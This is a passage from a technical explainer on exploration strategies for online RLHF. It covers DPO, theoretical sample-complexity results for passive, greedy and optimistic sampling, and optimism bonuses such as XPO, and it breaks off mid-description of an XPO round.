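# Uncertainty-driven exploration when generating responses for online RLHF

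## How online RLHF gathers comparisons, and where exploration enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which responses are better. A rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training then makes responses like it more likely. Developers apply RLHF to a model already trained on a large body of text and on examples of good answers. In online RLHF, rating and training alternate in rounds, and the model in training writes the responses for each new round. Raters therefore judge only responses that the model writes, which limits what it can learn from their choices.

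Most online RLHF samples responses from the current model, so variety comes only from the randomness of sampling. Uncertainty-driven exploration instead favors responses whose quality is still uncertain given the labels collected so far. Human labels are expensive, and researchers hope this method can reach a given model quality with fewer of them. It is not obvious that such exploration helps, because plain sampling is a strong baseline.

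### One round

Researchers treat the language model as a policy, written $\pi$, which gives each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. Training starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood after learning from example answers. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, study the process as a contextual bandit, a problem in which a learner sees a situation, takes one action and gets feedback on that action only. Here the prompt is the situation and the whole response is the action. A round then goes like this:

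1. Draw a prompt $x$ from a large collection.
2. Draw two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, from the current policy.
3. Ask a rater which is better. The answer is one comparison, or label.
4. Add the labelled pair to the data, update the policy, and start again with the new policy.

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, model the rater as a weighted coin: the label is a random draw, so the same pair can get different labels on different occasions. The usual assumption about the weight of the coin is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every response has a reward $r(x, y)$, a single number for how good it is, and that only the difference in rewards matters:

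$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A response has a 50% chance of being preferred if the two rewards are equal, 73% if its reward is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2. This is a strong assumption. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) calls it unreasonable for data pooled across many raters, which is how people gather comparisons at scale. Most of that paper still uses the assumption, as does most work on exploration.

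### From comparisons to a policy, and back to a reward

Training does not simply chase the highest reward. The estimated reward is unreliable for responses unlike those that raters have labelled, so the standard objective charges the policy for moving away from the reference:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The KL divergence is the average, over responses that $\pi$ writes, of $\log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving, and a small $\beta$ allows large moves. For any given reward function, the policy that maximises this objective has a closed form:

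$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A reward lead of 1 over another response multiplies a response's odds against it by about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$, and by about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it exactly for a language model.

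The older way around this has two stages. Developers fit a reward model to the comparisons by maximum likelihood, then use a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), to push the policy up the objective. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model by solving the closed form for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

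The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that anyone can compute from a winner $y^+$ and a loser $y^-$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

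This is logistic regression with $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the score, so a policy trained this way has an implicit reward. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training has made a response 100 times as likely as it was under the reference, its implicit reward is $0.1 \times \ln 100$, or about 0.46.

The reward has no absolute meaning. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the predicted choices don't change either. The best policy also stays the same, because $Z(x)$ grows by the same factor as each response's weight. Comparisons therefore determine the reward only up to a shift $c(x)$ for each prompt, a term that *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) writes out explicitly. Labels can show that one summary of an article is better than another, but no number of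 them can show that the summaries of one article are better than the summaries of a different one.

The shift can undermine exploration methods that inflate rewards, because training can raise the rewards by increasing $c(x)$ without changing the policy. Li, Oh and Li (2025) prove in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that one published form of bonus has no effect on the trained policy under the KL penalty.

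### Offline, iterative and fully online collection

Offline RLHF gathers all its comparisons before training starts. The responses may come from the reference policy or from quite different models. Iterative collection alternates a few times between labelling a large batch and training on it. Fully online collection updates the policy after every small batch. When the update is DPO, these two approaches are called iterative DPO and online DPO, and they differ only in how many pairs each version of the policy generates before the next update.

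Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, ran all three regimes on the same 200,000 prompts with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google, which gives a sense of the sizes. (They call the iterative regime "periodic".)

| Regime | Model that writes the compared responses | Comparisons between refreshes |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The reference policy throughout | No refresh |
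| Iterative | The policy from the last full training run | 25,600 |
| Fully online | The current policy | 64 |

The word "online" also leaves open whether people or a model compare the responses, and few of these experiments used people. Asghari and colleagues simulated the rater with a reward model built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. Dong and colleagues trained a preference model to stand in for people because they could not afford new human labels.

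### How much fresh responses help by themselves

Plain online sampling is the baseline that exploration methods have to beat, so it matters how much it already gains over offline training. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this gain early on in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. At each step they drew two responses from the current policy, a small version of Google's PaLM 2, had a large PaLM 2 pick the better one, and applied a DPO update. Human raters compared the resulting model with one trained by offline DPO on existing human labels. On summaries of Reddit posts, they preferred the online model 63.7% of the time and the offline model 7.7%, and the rest were ties. For helpfulness the figures were 58.6% and 20.2%, and for harmlessness 60.3% and 3.8%.

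However, the two models differed in their labels as well as their responses, and fresh responses did not make up for poor labels. The online model won 82.1% of its automatically judged comparisons with the offline one when the largest PaLM 2 was the annotator, but only 35.8% when the smallest was.

Old data goes stale partly because policies differ greatly in what they write. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) compared various starting models' own responses with responses from an existing dataset, over 2,000 prompts. The models gave their own responses the higher probability in 84.3% to 96.5% of comparisons. Training moves a policy's responses further from the old data. Dong and colleagues argue that a reward model fitted to early, mediocre responses becomes unreliable as the policy starts to write better ones, and that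 labels on the newer responses make it reliable again.

That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the gap also appears when the online run gets no new outside judgements. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained a preference model on a fixed set of comparisons and used it to label fresh responses for the online run, while the offline run trained directly on the same comparisons. Across four open datasets, the online runs generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and they reached a higher peak. Neither the greater variety of online data nor the quality of the offline responses convincingly explained the difference. The offline policies were better at telling which of two responses would win, but worse at writing good ones. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the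 models they used were not the strongest of their day.

Swamy and colleagues made the puzzle harder by proving that online and offline training end at the same policy under idealised conditions, and by pointing out that sampling from a model cannot create information that the comparisons lack. The explanation that held up best in their experiments is that judging a response is often easier to learn than writing one. A reward model learns to judge from limited data, and online training then searches only among policies that do well by the reward model's simple standard.

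In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how fresh the responses need to be. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO against a fixed reward model and varied only how often they synchronized the model generating responses with the model being trained. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended instructions judged by a language model, the length-adjusted win rate was 53.2% offline, 81.6% with synchronization every ten updates, and 83.1% with synchronization every update. On 500 math problems with answers checked by a program, synchronizing every hundred updates did as well as synchronizing every update. Fairly fresh responses therefore give most of the benefit, which makes it more practical to collect human ratings in batches.

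Kim and colleagues offer a theoretical account of how plain sampling improves over time, even though nothing in the algorithm encourages novelty. Each update moves the policy closer to the best one, so the next batch contains more of the responses worth comparing and is more informative than the last. For a simplified family of policies, they prove that the error shrinks geometrically from round to round, provided each batch is large enough.

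Asghari and colleagues report that their exploring algorithm matched offline RLHF with less than a tenth of the labels, but that saving includes any gain from moving from offline to online training. The fair comparison for an exploration method is an online run with the same update rule and no exploration.

### Passive exploration and the response that nobody labels

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "passive exploration" for sampling both responses from the current policy with no mechanism to encourage diversity, so exploration comes only from the policy's own randomness. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) similarly describes online preference training as mostly reshaping what a model already does, and as still constrained by what the model produces.

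This fails in the following example. Suppose that for some prompt, nearly all the policy's responses have reward 0, but one has reward 2. Raters would prefer that response to a response with reward 0 88% of the time, but the reference policy writes it only once in a million attempts.

- After 10,000 comparisons on this prompt, which is 20,000 sampled responses, the chance that the good response has appeared even once is about 2%.
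- An even chance of seeing it once takes about 347,000 comparisons.
- Until it appears, raters only compare equally good responses. Their labels are coin flips, so the policy has no reason to move and the odds do not improve.

How much passive sampling loses by missing the good response depends on $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the closed form above multiplies the good response's odds by $e^2$, about 7, so even the ideal policy would almost never write it, and passive sampling loses almost nothing. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Guo and colleagues used for DPO, the factor is $e^{20}$, about 485 million. The ideal policy would then write the good response 99.8% of the time, but passive sampling would still miss it. Xie and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons online DPO needs can grow exponentially in $1/\beta$.

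The example is harsher than practice in treating the good response as unrelated to all the others. A language model generalises, so labels that favour clear reasoning on other prompts can raise the probability of a clear proof on this one. Real training runs depend on this, since they may show each prompt only once. Much of the disagreement over exploration is about how often valuable responses are as isolated as the example supposes, which is an empirical question.

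### Two meanings of a 50–50 prediction

Active exploration changes which responses the model generates, or which ones raters compare, so that the labels reduce uncertainty about the reward. The predicted chance that one response beats another is a poor guide to that uncertainty. A prediction of 50% can mean that the two responses are equally good, in which case raters will split no matter how many are asked. It can also mean that one response is clearly better but the data do not yet show which. Only the uncertainty in the second case is epistemic, meaning that more comparisons would remove it, while the rest is noise in the raters' choices.

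One way to separate them is to keep many reward models that all fit the existing labels and measure how much they disagree. If every model predicts 50% for a pair, the variance of their predictions is zero, and a label on that pair gives no reason to favor one model over another. If half the models predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16, and a single label shifts the odds between the two groups from 1:1 to 9:1.

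Asghari and colleagues' system measures disagreement across an ensemble of 100 predictions. In one example, the prompt asked whether a remark about getting water from vegetables was positive or negative in sentiment. Among sixteen sampled responses, disagreement was lowest for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. It was highest for "positive" and "Neutral.", which give different answers, so a rater's choice between them is informative.

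### Three strategies, acting in two places

Researchers have tried three main ways to act on epistemic uncertainty. Optimism favours responses whose reward could still be high given the labels so far. Either the response turns out to be good, or its label corrects the overestimate. Posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling, draws one plausible reward function at random and chooses responses as if it were true. Its choices vary widely while many reward functions remain plausible, and vary less as labels rule them out. Information-seeking methods select the pair of responses whose label is expected to be most informative, even if neither response is likely to be the best.

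Developers can apply these strategies in the training loss or when choosing what to send to raters. Xie and colleagues change the loss, adding an optimism bonus to DPO in what they describe as a one-line change. The bonus alters the next policy, so in principle it can raise the probability of responses that the current policy rarely generates. But it also alters the policy that developers are trying to improve, and a badly designed bonus can make that policy worse.

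Asghari and colleagues leave the policy's sampling unchanged, generate sixteen candidates for each prompt and choose which two to compare. This keeps exploration out of the policy's training loss, but the method can only choose from responses the policy has just generated. In the one-in-a-million example, generating sixteen candidates instead of two reduces the number of prompts needed for a 50% chance of seeing the good response from about 347,000 to about 43,000.

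## Proofs about passive sampling: when it fails and when it is enough

The exponential delay of online DPO at small $\beta$ comes from a problem much like the one-in-a-million example above. Other papers prove that a learner can learn quickly by sampling from its current best policy, with no exploration bonus. Their results are compatible with this delay because the guarantees for plain sampling also get exponentially worse as $\beta$ shrinks.

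### A problem on which online DPO gets stuck

Xie and colleagues use one prompt with two possible responses. The better response has reward 1 and the worse one has reward 1/2. The reference policy writes the better response with probability $p = e^{-1/(8\beta)}$, and the learner only has to choose between two candidates, the reference policy and the ideal policy. For any $\beta$ below $(\ln 2)/8$, about 0.087, they prove that with constant probability online DPO stays at least 1/8 below the best possible value of the objective $J$ for up to

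$$T = \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds of one comparison each.

Training starts at the reference policy, so both sampled responses are the worse one with probability $(1-p)^2$. The rater then compares a response with itself, the two log-ratios in the DPO loss cancel, and the loss is $\ln 2$ for every policy. All candidates fit the data equally well, so the proof can assume that the learner keeps the reference policy. (Gradient descent would also keep it, since a constant loss has zero gradient.) The probability that this happens in every one of the $T$ rounds approaches $1/e$, about 37%, as $\beta$ shrinks.

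The exponential comes from the choice of $p$. Moving all the probability to the better response incurs a KL penalty of $\beta \ln(1/p)$, which is exactly 1/8 here, and raises the reward by at least 1/4. A learner that does not make this move therefore loses at least 1/8. With a smaller $\beta$ the penalty is smaller, so the good response can be exponentially rarer and still be worth generating.

| $\beta$ | Chance that the reference policy writes the better response | Rounds for which online DPO can stay stuck |
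|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 in 12 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 1 in 518 | 259 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 268,000 | 134,000 |

A delay of six rounds is negligible, and the theorem doesn't cover $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting for DPO. But these numbers depend on the scale of the rewards. If the two rewards were 10 and 5, online DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ would have the same delay of 134,000 rounds. A gap of 5 is large but not absurd: under the Bradley–Terry model, it means that raters choose the better response 99.3% of the time.

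Online DPO fails because it never asks raters to compare the two responses, not because the labels carry too little information. With rewards of 1 and 1/2, raters prefer the better response 62% of the time, so a learner given 200 comparisons of the pair would pick the right policy with a probability of about 96%, whatever the value of $\beta$. Xie and colleagues point out that iterative and offline DPO fail on the same example, so this is a different problem from the staleness of offline data.

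Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, restate the result in a more general form. They measure coverage by the largest factor by which the ideal policy raises the probability of any response:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

A large value means poor coverage. In the two-response example it is close to $1/p$, and for the one-in-a-million response with $\beta = 0.1$ it is close to a million. If rewards span a range of $R_{\max}$, then in the worst case online DPO needs a number of labels of the order of

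$$\min\{C_{\text{cov}},\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\}.$$

A small $\beta$ does no harm by itself if the reference policy already produces good responses reasonably often. If $\beta$ is larger than $R_{\max}$, the exponential is below 3, and Foster and colleagues note that online DPO is then efficient without modification.

### Why a KL penalty speeds up learning

The positive results come from a property of the KL-regularised objective that the earliest analyses did not use. Theorists usually measure a learner by its regret, the total shortfall from the best policy over $T$ rounds. The best achievable regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$ in ordinary bandit problems, which have no KL penalty, but it can grow like $\log T$ when the penalty is included.

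The reason is that small errors in the estimated reward lower $J$ very little. For any policy $\pi$, the shortfall in $J$ equals $\beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Take two equally good responses to which the reference policy gives 50% each, and suppose the learner overestimates the reward of one by $\delta$. The log-odds of that response are then off by $\delta/\beta$, and for small errors the shortfall is about $\delta^2/(8\beta)$. With $\beta = 1$, an error of 0.1 lowers $J$ by about 0.00125, and halving the error divides the shortfall by four.

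A learner without the penalty always picks the response that looks best. If it ranks two responses in the wrong order, it loses the full difference in reward between them, so its loss can be as large as its estimation error. Estimation errors typically shrink like $1/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ rounds. Over a million rounds, $1/\sqrt{t}$ adds up to about 2,000, while its square, $1/t$, adds up to about 14.

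Xiong and colleagues had proved the first guarantees for RLHF with the KL penalty, but at the slower rate. They assume that the reward is a linear function of $k$ known features of the prompt and response. In each round, one response comes from the best policy for the current reward estimate, and the other comes from a second policy, called the enhancer, chosen only to make the comparison informative. If existing data already cover the ideal policy well, the enhancer is just the reference policy and no active exploration is needed. Otherwise, it is the policy whose responses differ most from the first policy's in directions that are still uncertain after past comparisons, within a limit on how far it may move from the first policy. Getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy takes on the order of $k^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons.

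*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) improves the dependence on $\varepsilon$ from $1/\varepsilon^2$ to $1/\varepsilon$ with a two-stage sampling scheme. For a class of $N$ candidate reward functions, it needs on the order of

$$\max\!\left(\frac{D^2}{\beta^2},\; \frac{1}{\beta\varepsilon}\right) \log N$$

samples, where $D$ measures how well the reference policy covers the alternatives. The paper also proves a lower bound of order $\log N/(\beta\varepsilon)$ for small $\varepsilon$, so the second term cannot be improved by much. The coverage term doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$, which makes it a fixed entry fee. Anyone who wants a very accurate policy will hardly notice it, but with poor coverage it can exceed any realistic labelling budget.

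*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) removes the coverage condition by using optimism. The algorithm fits a reward function, adds a bonus large enough that the estimate is almost never too low, and samples from the policy that is optimal for the inflated reward. Its regret is at most of order $(d/\beta)\log(NT)$, where $d$ is the eluder dimension, which roughly counts how often a function that fits all the old data can still mispredict new data. This dimension is finite and modest for linear rewards. With $k$ features and standard scaling, a lemma that Xiong and colleagues use implies that a standard measure of uncertainty can exceed 1 at most about $3.9k$ times, however long training lasts.

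Zhao and colleagues assume that the learner receives a noisy numerical reward for each response. They say the result extends readily to comparisons but don't work out the extension. Like most results in this area, theirs also assumes that the candidate class contains the true reward function, which nobody can check for a real reward model.

### Sampling without a bonus

That proof uses optimism only to change which responses the error is averaged over. The proof first bounds the shortfall by a squared error averaged over the responses of a policy between the learned policy and the ideal one. The learner never samples from this policy. When the estimate is optimistic, meaning the estimated reward is never too low, the same bound holds with the average taken over the learner's own responses, for which it has data.

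Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, found another way to close this gap. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the closed form for the best policy implies that every policy that could be optimal satisfies

$$e^{-1/\beta} \;\le\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \;\le\; e^{1/\beta}.$$

No candidate policy can make a response more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference policy does. Responses from the reference policy therefore cover every candidate up to that factor, so the proof can replace the in-between policy with the reference policy, and it needs no optimism.

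The algorithm fits a reward function to all comparisons by maximum likelihood and computes the best policy for that estimate, without adjusting it for uncertainty. It then draws one response from this policy and the other from the reference policy. Apart from the second response, this is passive exploration. Its regret is at most of order $e^{1/\beta}\, d \log(NT)$.

Wu, Yang and colleagues get the same rate without assuming the Bradley–Terry model or any reward. Their learner models the probability that one response beats another and looks for a policy that no other policy can beat on average after KL penalties. The best earlier regret bound for this setting was of order $\sqrt{T}$.

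The factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is easy to overlook next to $\log T$, but it dominates everything else when $\beta$ is small. An offline theorem in the same paper has explicit constants and shows the scale. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, the method needs

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{6}{\beta}\, e^{2/\beta + 1}\, C\, \frac{\log(N/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

comparisons, where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure and $C$ measures how well the data cover the reference policy's own responses. With perfect coverage, $C = 1$, the factor in front of $\log(N/\delta)/\varepsilon$ is about 120 for $\beta = 1$ and about 79 billion for $\beta = 0.1$. These are worst-case bounds and real problems may be much easier. Even so, at $\beta = 0.1$ the theorem gives no practical assurance.

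The paper's simulations agree with the theory. On a linear problem with six possible responses, greedy sampling and optimism converged at very similar rates, and greedy sampling accumulated slightly more regret. But the simulations set $\beta = 1$, where the extra factor is only 2.7, so they can't show how greedy sampling performs at small $\beta$, where Xie and colleagues' example is a problem for it.

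### Spending labels where errors cost most

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, extend these results to penalties other than KL. An $f$-divergence measures the distance between two distributions by averaging a convex function $f$ of their probability ratio, and KL is the case $f(u) = u \log u$. Some researchers prefer other $f$-divergences because these more strongly discourage the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model.

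Their first algorithm uses optimism, learns from comparisons and has logarithmic regret. The regret bound contains a constant that depends on $f$. The constant is 1 for KL, so the KL bound has the same order as Zhao and colleagues' bound, $(d/\beta)\log(NT)$. It is below 1 for a mixture of KL and chi-squared divergence, and at least 1 for forward KL, which swaps the two distributions.

The second algorithm has no bonus and never estimates uncertainty. The best policy is the reference policy multiplied by some function of the reward. Where that function is steep, a small error in the estimated reward changes the policy a lot, so the algorithm samples responses in proportion to the function's derivative.

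In the special case of KL, the function is an exponential, which is its own derivative, so the steepness-based sampler is the current policy. The algorithm draws some pairs from this policy. For the others, it draws one response from a version of the policy tilted towards high estimated reward and one from a version tilted towards low estimated reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, the mixture formula assigns 50% to 56% of pairs to the tilted versions.

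This scheme achieves a shortfall of order $d/T$ after $T$ comparisons, where $d$ is now the number of reward parameters. The proof shows that the labels reduce error most in the directions where errors add most to the shortfall. It also gives the distribution of the shortfall. With 25 parameters, the shortfall has at most about a 2% chance of exceeding twice the typical bound. With KL regularization, the bound grows only like $1/\beta$, with no exponential factor.

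That guarantee doesn't escape the lower bound, because it is asymptotic. It describes the limit of very many comparisons, when the learner has already seen every response that matters, so it doesn't account for the time needed to find a rare response. The tilting barely shortens that time. With rewards between 0 and 1, it can make a response at most $e$ times as likely, so a one-in-a-million response becomes at best a one-in-370,000 response. The method is efficient for estimating rewards among responses that the policy already writes.

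In simulations with ten possible responses and 25 features, this second algorithm did better than optimism, and greedy sampling was competitive with both. Wu, Shi and colleagues attribute greedy sampling's performance to the penalty, which keeps the policy random enough to explore a little by itself. That randomness helps a lot when there are only ten responses to choose from.

### How the two sets of results fit together

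The main guarantees are easier to compare side by side. They omit constants and sometimes logarithmic factors, and all assume that the candidate class contains the truth.

| Result | Feedback | How the learner picks responses | Guarantee | Dependence on $\beta$ and coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | Comparisons | Best guess against an uncertainty-seeking policy | $k^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons | No coverage needed |
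| *Sharp Analysis* | Numerical rewards | Two-stage mixture | $\max(D^2/\beta^2,\, 1/(\beta\varepsilon))$ samples | Reference coverage $D$ sets a fixed cost |
| Zhao and colleagues | Numerical rewards | Optimism | Regret $(d/\beta)\log T$ | No coverage needed |
| Wu, Yang and colleagues | Comparisons | Best guess against the reference | Regret $e^{1/\beta} d \log T$ | Exponential in $1/\beta$ |
| Wu, Shi and colleagues, first algorithm | Comparisons | Optimism | Regret $(d/\beta)\log T$ under KL | No coverage needed |
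| Wu, Shi and colleagues, second algorithm | Comparisons | Steepness-based sampling | Shortfall $d/(\beta T)$ under KL, for large $T$ | Leaves out the time to find rare responses |

Learning from comparisons can add a second exponential factor, which depends on the size of the rewards and not on coverage. When one response is far better than another, raters choose it almost every time, so their labels give little information about how much better it is. In Xiong and colleagues' offline theorem, this factor is roughly $e^B$, where $B$ bounds the size of the reward parameters. Zhao and colleagues describe it as $e^{1/\beta}$, but under Xiong and colleagues' definitions it depends on $B$.

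Plain sampling works because the KL penalty keeps the optimal policy's probabilities within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of the reference policy's. With $\beta = 1$ that factor is about 2.7, so the reference policy covers every response worth finding. With $\beta = 0.05$ it is about 485 million, and the limit helps little.

Xie and colleagues' example also applies to greedy sampling. Until the better response appears, the learner has no reason to leave the reference policy, so it keeps drawing both responses in each comparison from that policy. With constant probability, this continues for $\frac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds with regret of at least 1/8 per round, for a total of at least $\frac{1}{16}e^{1/(8\beta)}$. If greedy sampling breaks ties in favour of the reference policy, some exponential dependence on $1/\beta$ is therefore unavoidable. A learner that broke ties the other way would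 try the rare response at once, which is essentially what optimism does.

The exponents $1/(8\beta)$ and $1/\beta$ are far apart, though. At $\beta = 0.05$ the lower bound guarantees only six wasted rounds, while the upper bound contains a factor of 485 million. The upper bound is weak at $\beta = 0.1$ too. If the remaining factors multiply to 100, it is uninformative until the learner has collected more than a million comparisons. The theorems establish that optimism can help a great deal when $\beta$ is small and coverage is poor, but not that a typical language model, at the $\beta$ that developers use, is in that situation.

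### Few labels, but a great deal of computation

All of these results concern the number of labels or reward samples needed. They don't cover the work of finding the responses to label, which Foster and colleagues show can be prohibitive even when few labels are needed.

The analysis counts the responses that receive a reward separately from those that the algorithm has to sample from a model. It uses a simplified family of policies whose log-odds relative to the reference policy are linear in $d$ features, much like a language model with only its last layer trained. In this family, optimistic exploration can learn from roughly $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ reward labels, however poor the coverage is.

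Sampling has no such shortcut. Foster and colleagues prove that, when $d$ is at least $1/\beta^3$ and rewards span a range of 1, any algorithm must either label a constant fraction of all possible responses or draw at least on the order of

$$\min\{C_{\text{cov}},\; e^{1/(2\beta)}\}$$

samples. At $\beta = 0.1$ the exponential is only 148, but at $\beta = 0.02$ it is about 72 billion. The bound holds even if the algorithm can sample from any policy in the family, and it takes only one prompt.

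The proof uses a problem with a single good response that the algorithm must find. A policy in the family generates this response with reasonable probability only if its parameters point almost exactly in the right direction. The algorithm can guess directions, which takes exponentially many attempts in $d$ dimensions, or sample from the reference policy until the response appears, which takes about $C_{\text{cov}}$ attempts. Better exploration can spare raters from reading many poor responses, but a model still has to generate them.

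This trade can be worthwhile, since a sampled response usually costs far less than a human judgement. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that makes it explicitly:

1. For each prompt, it draws many pairs of responses from the reference policy. It requests rewards only if it finds a pair whose features differ in a direction that earlier pairs have not covered. The number of labelled pairs stays bounded however many pairs it draws.
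2. It fits a reward model and samples new responses by rejection sampling: it draws from the reference policy and keeps responses with a probability that rises with their estimated reward. It ignores the estimate in directions that the first stage left uncertain.

The number of samples grows in proportion to $C_{\text{cov}}$, which matches the lower bound's dependence on coverage, but the number of labels does not depend on $C_{\text{cov}}$. The trained policy is itself a rejection sampler, so each reply to a user can also take around $C_{\text{cov}}$ draws, which could mean a million draws for the one-in-a-million response. The method is therefore practical only where the reference policy is already fairly good.

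Exploring step by step could reduce the computation needed. Suppose a good response consists of 20 steps, and the ideal policy makes each step twice as likely as the reference does. The probability ratio is $2^{20}$, about a million, over the whole response, but only 2 at each step. Foster and colleagues prove that the computation needed can depend on the per-step ratio if the algorithm explores from partial responses. Their proof requires the ideal policy to have a simple form at every step, which isn't guaranteed even if it has a simple form over whole responses. They regard the result as a proof of concept.

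They also prove a negative result about changing the training loss, which is how optimism bonuses for DPO work. An algorithm that explores by minimising a modified loss over the simplified family sends only responses from policies in that family for labelling. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no algorithm limited to such responses can keep both its label count and its running time manageable on every problem, even if the running time may grow exponentially in $1/\beta$. SpannerSampling avoids this because its rejection sampler lies outside the family.

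The result is about worst cases, so it doesn't show that a bonus fails on real language models. But the proofs for such bonuses assume that training finds the exact minimiser of the modified loss, whereas in practice developers run gradient descent and take the policy it reaches. For Xie and colleagues' bonus, the theorem implies that no efficient algorithm can always find that minimiser.

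## Optimism bonuses in the training loss: how they work and what is proved

Optimism comes from the study of bandit problems. The classic upper-confidence method scores each option by its average reward so far plus a margin that shrinks each time the option is tried, then picks the option with the highest score. Suppose one option has averaged 0.60 over 1,000 tries and another 0.50 over four tries. If the margin after $n$ tries is $1/\sqrt{n}$, the scores are 0.63 and 1.00, so the learner tries the second option again.

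The margin has a formula when the reward is a linear function of known features, but no similar formula exists for a language model. Very different settings of its billions of parameters can fit the same comparisons, so nobody can write down the set of plausible reward functions, let alone search it for the most promising response. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) gives this difficulty as a key reason why earlier online methods did not explore. An ensemble of reward models can approximate the set, but this requires training and running every model in it. An optimism bonus avoids the calculation by building optimism into the training loss.

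### Fitting the comparisons with a bias towards high value

Let $\ell(r)$ be the usual loss for fitting a reward function $r$ to the comparisons, and let $J(r,\pi)$ be the KL-regularised objective with $r$ as the reward. The recipe is to choose

$$\hat r = \arg\min_r \Big\{ \ell(r) - \alpha \max_\pi J(r,\pi) \Big\},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the optimism, and then to collect the next comparisons with the best policy for $\hat r$. Of two reward functions that fit the data equally well, the recipe prefers the one under which a policy could do better. Cen and colleagues trace the idea to a 1982 paper on adaptive control.

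The margin shrinks as comparisons accumulate, without anyone calculating it. Suppose raters have compared a new response $n$ times with a familiar one and split evenly. Raising the new response's estimated reward by a small $\delta$ increases the loss by about $n\delta^2/8$ and increases the best attainable value by about $w\delta$, where $w$ is the probability that the policy gives that response. The best compromise is $\delta = 4\alpha w/n$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $w = 0.5$, the estimated reward rises by 0.5 after four comparisons and by 0.005 after 400. If there are no comparisons, the data do not limit the increase.

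The maximum over policies looks expensive, but the closed form for the best policy removes it. If $\pi_r$ is the best policy for the reward $r$, then every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ satisfies

$$V_r(x) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $V_r(x) = \beta \log Z(x)$ is the best attainable value on that prompt. The left side doesn't depend on $y$, so any response will do for computing it. If the reward of that response is held constant, the value rises exactly when the policy's log-probability of the response falls. A developer can therefore make the fit more optimistic by lowering the probability of some chosen set of responses, without a separate reward model.

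In May 2024, three groups independently turned this into a modified DPO loss. Their losses are nearly the same, but their theorems differ considerably.

### Exploratory preference optimization

The version with the strongest theorem is exploratory preference optimization (XPO), by Xie and colleagues. It needs a second source of responses, the sampler, which in the main version is the reference policy. Each round has four steps:

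1. Draw a prompt $x_t$.
2. Draw one response from the current policy $\pi_t$ and another, $\tilde y_t$, from the sampler.
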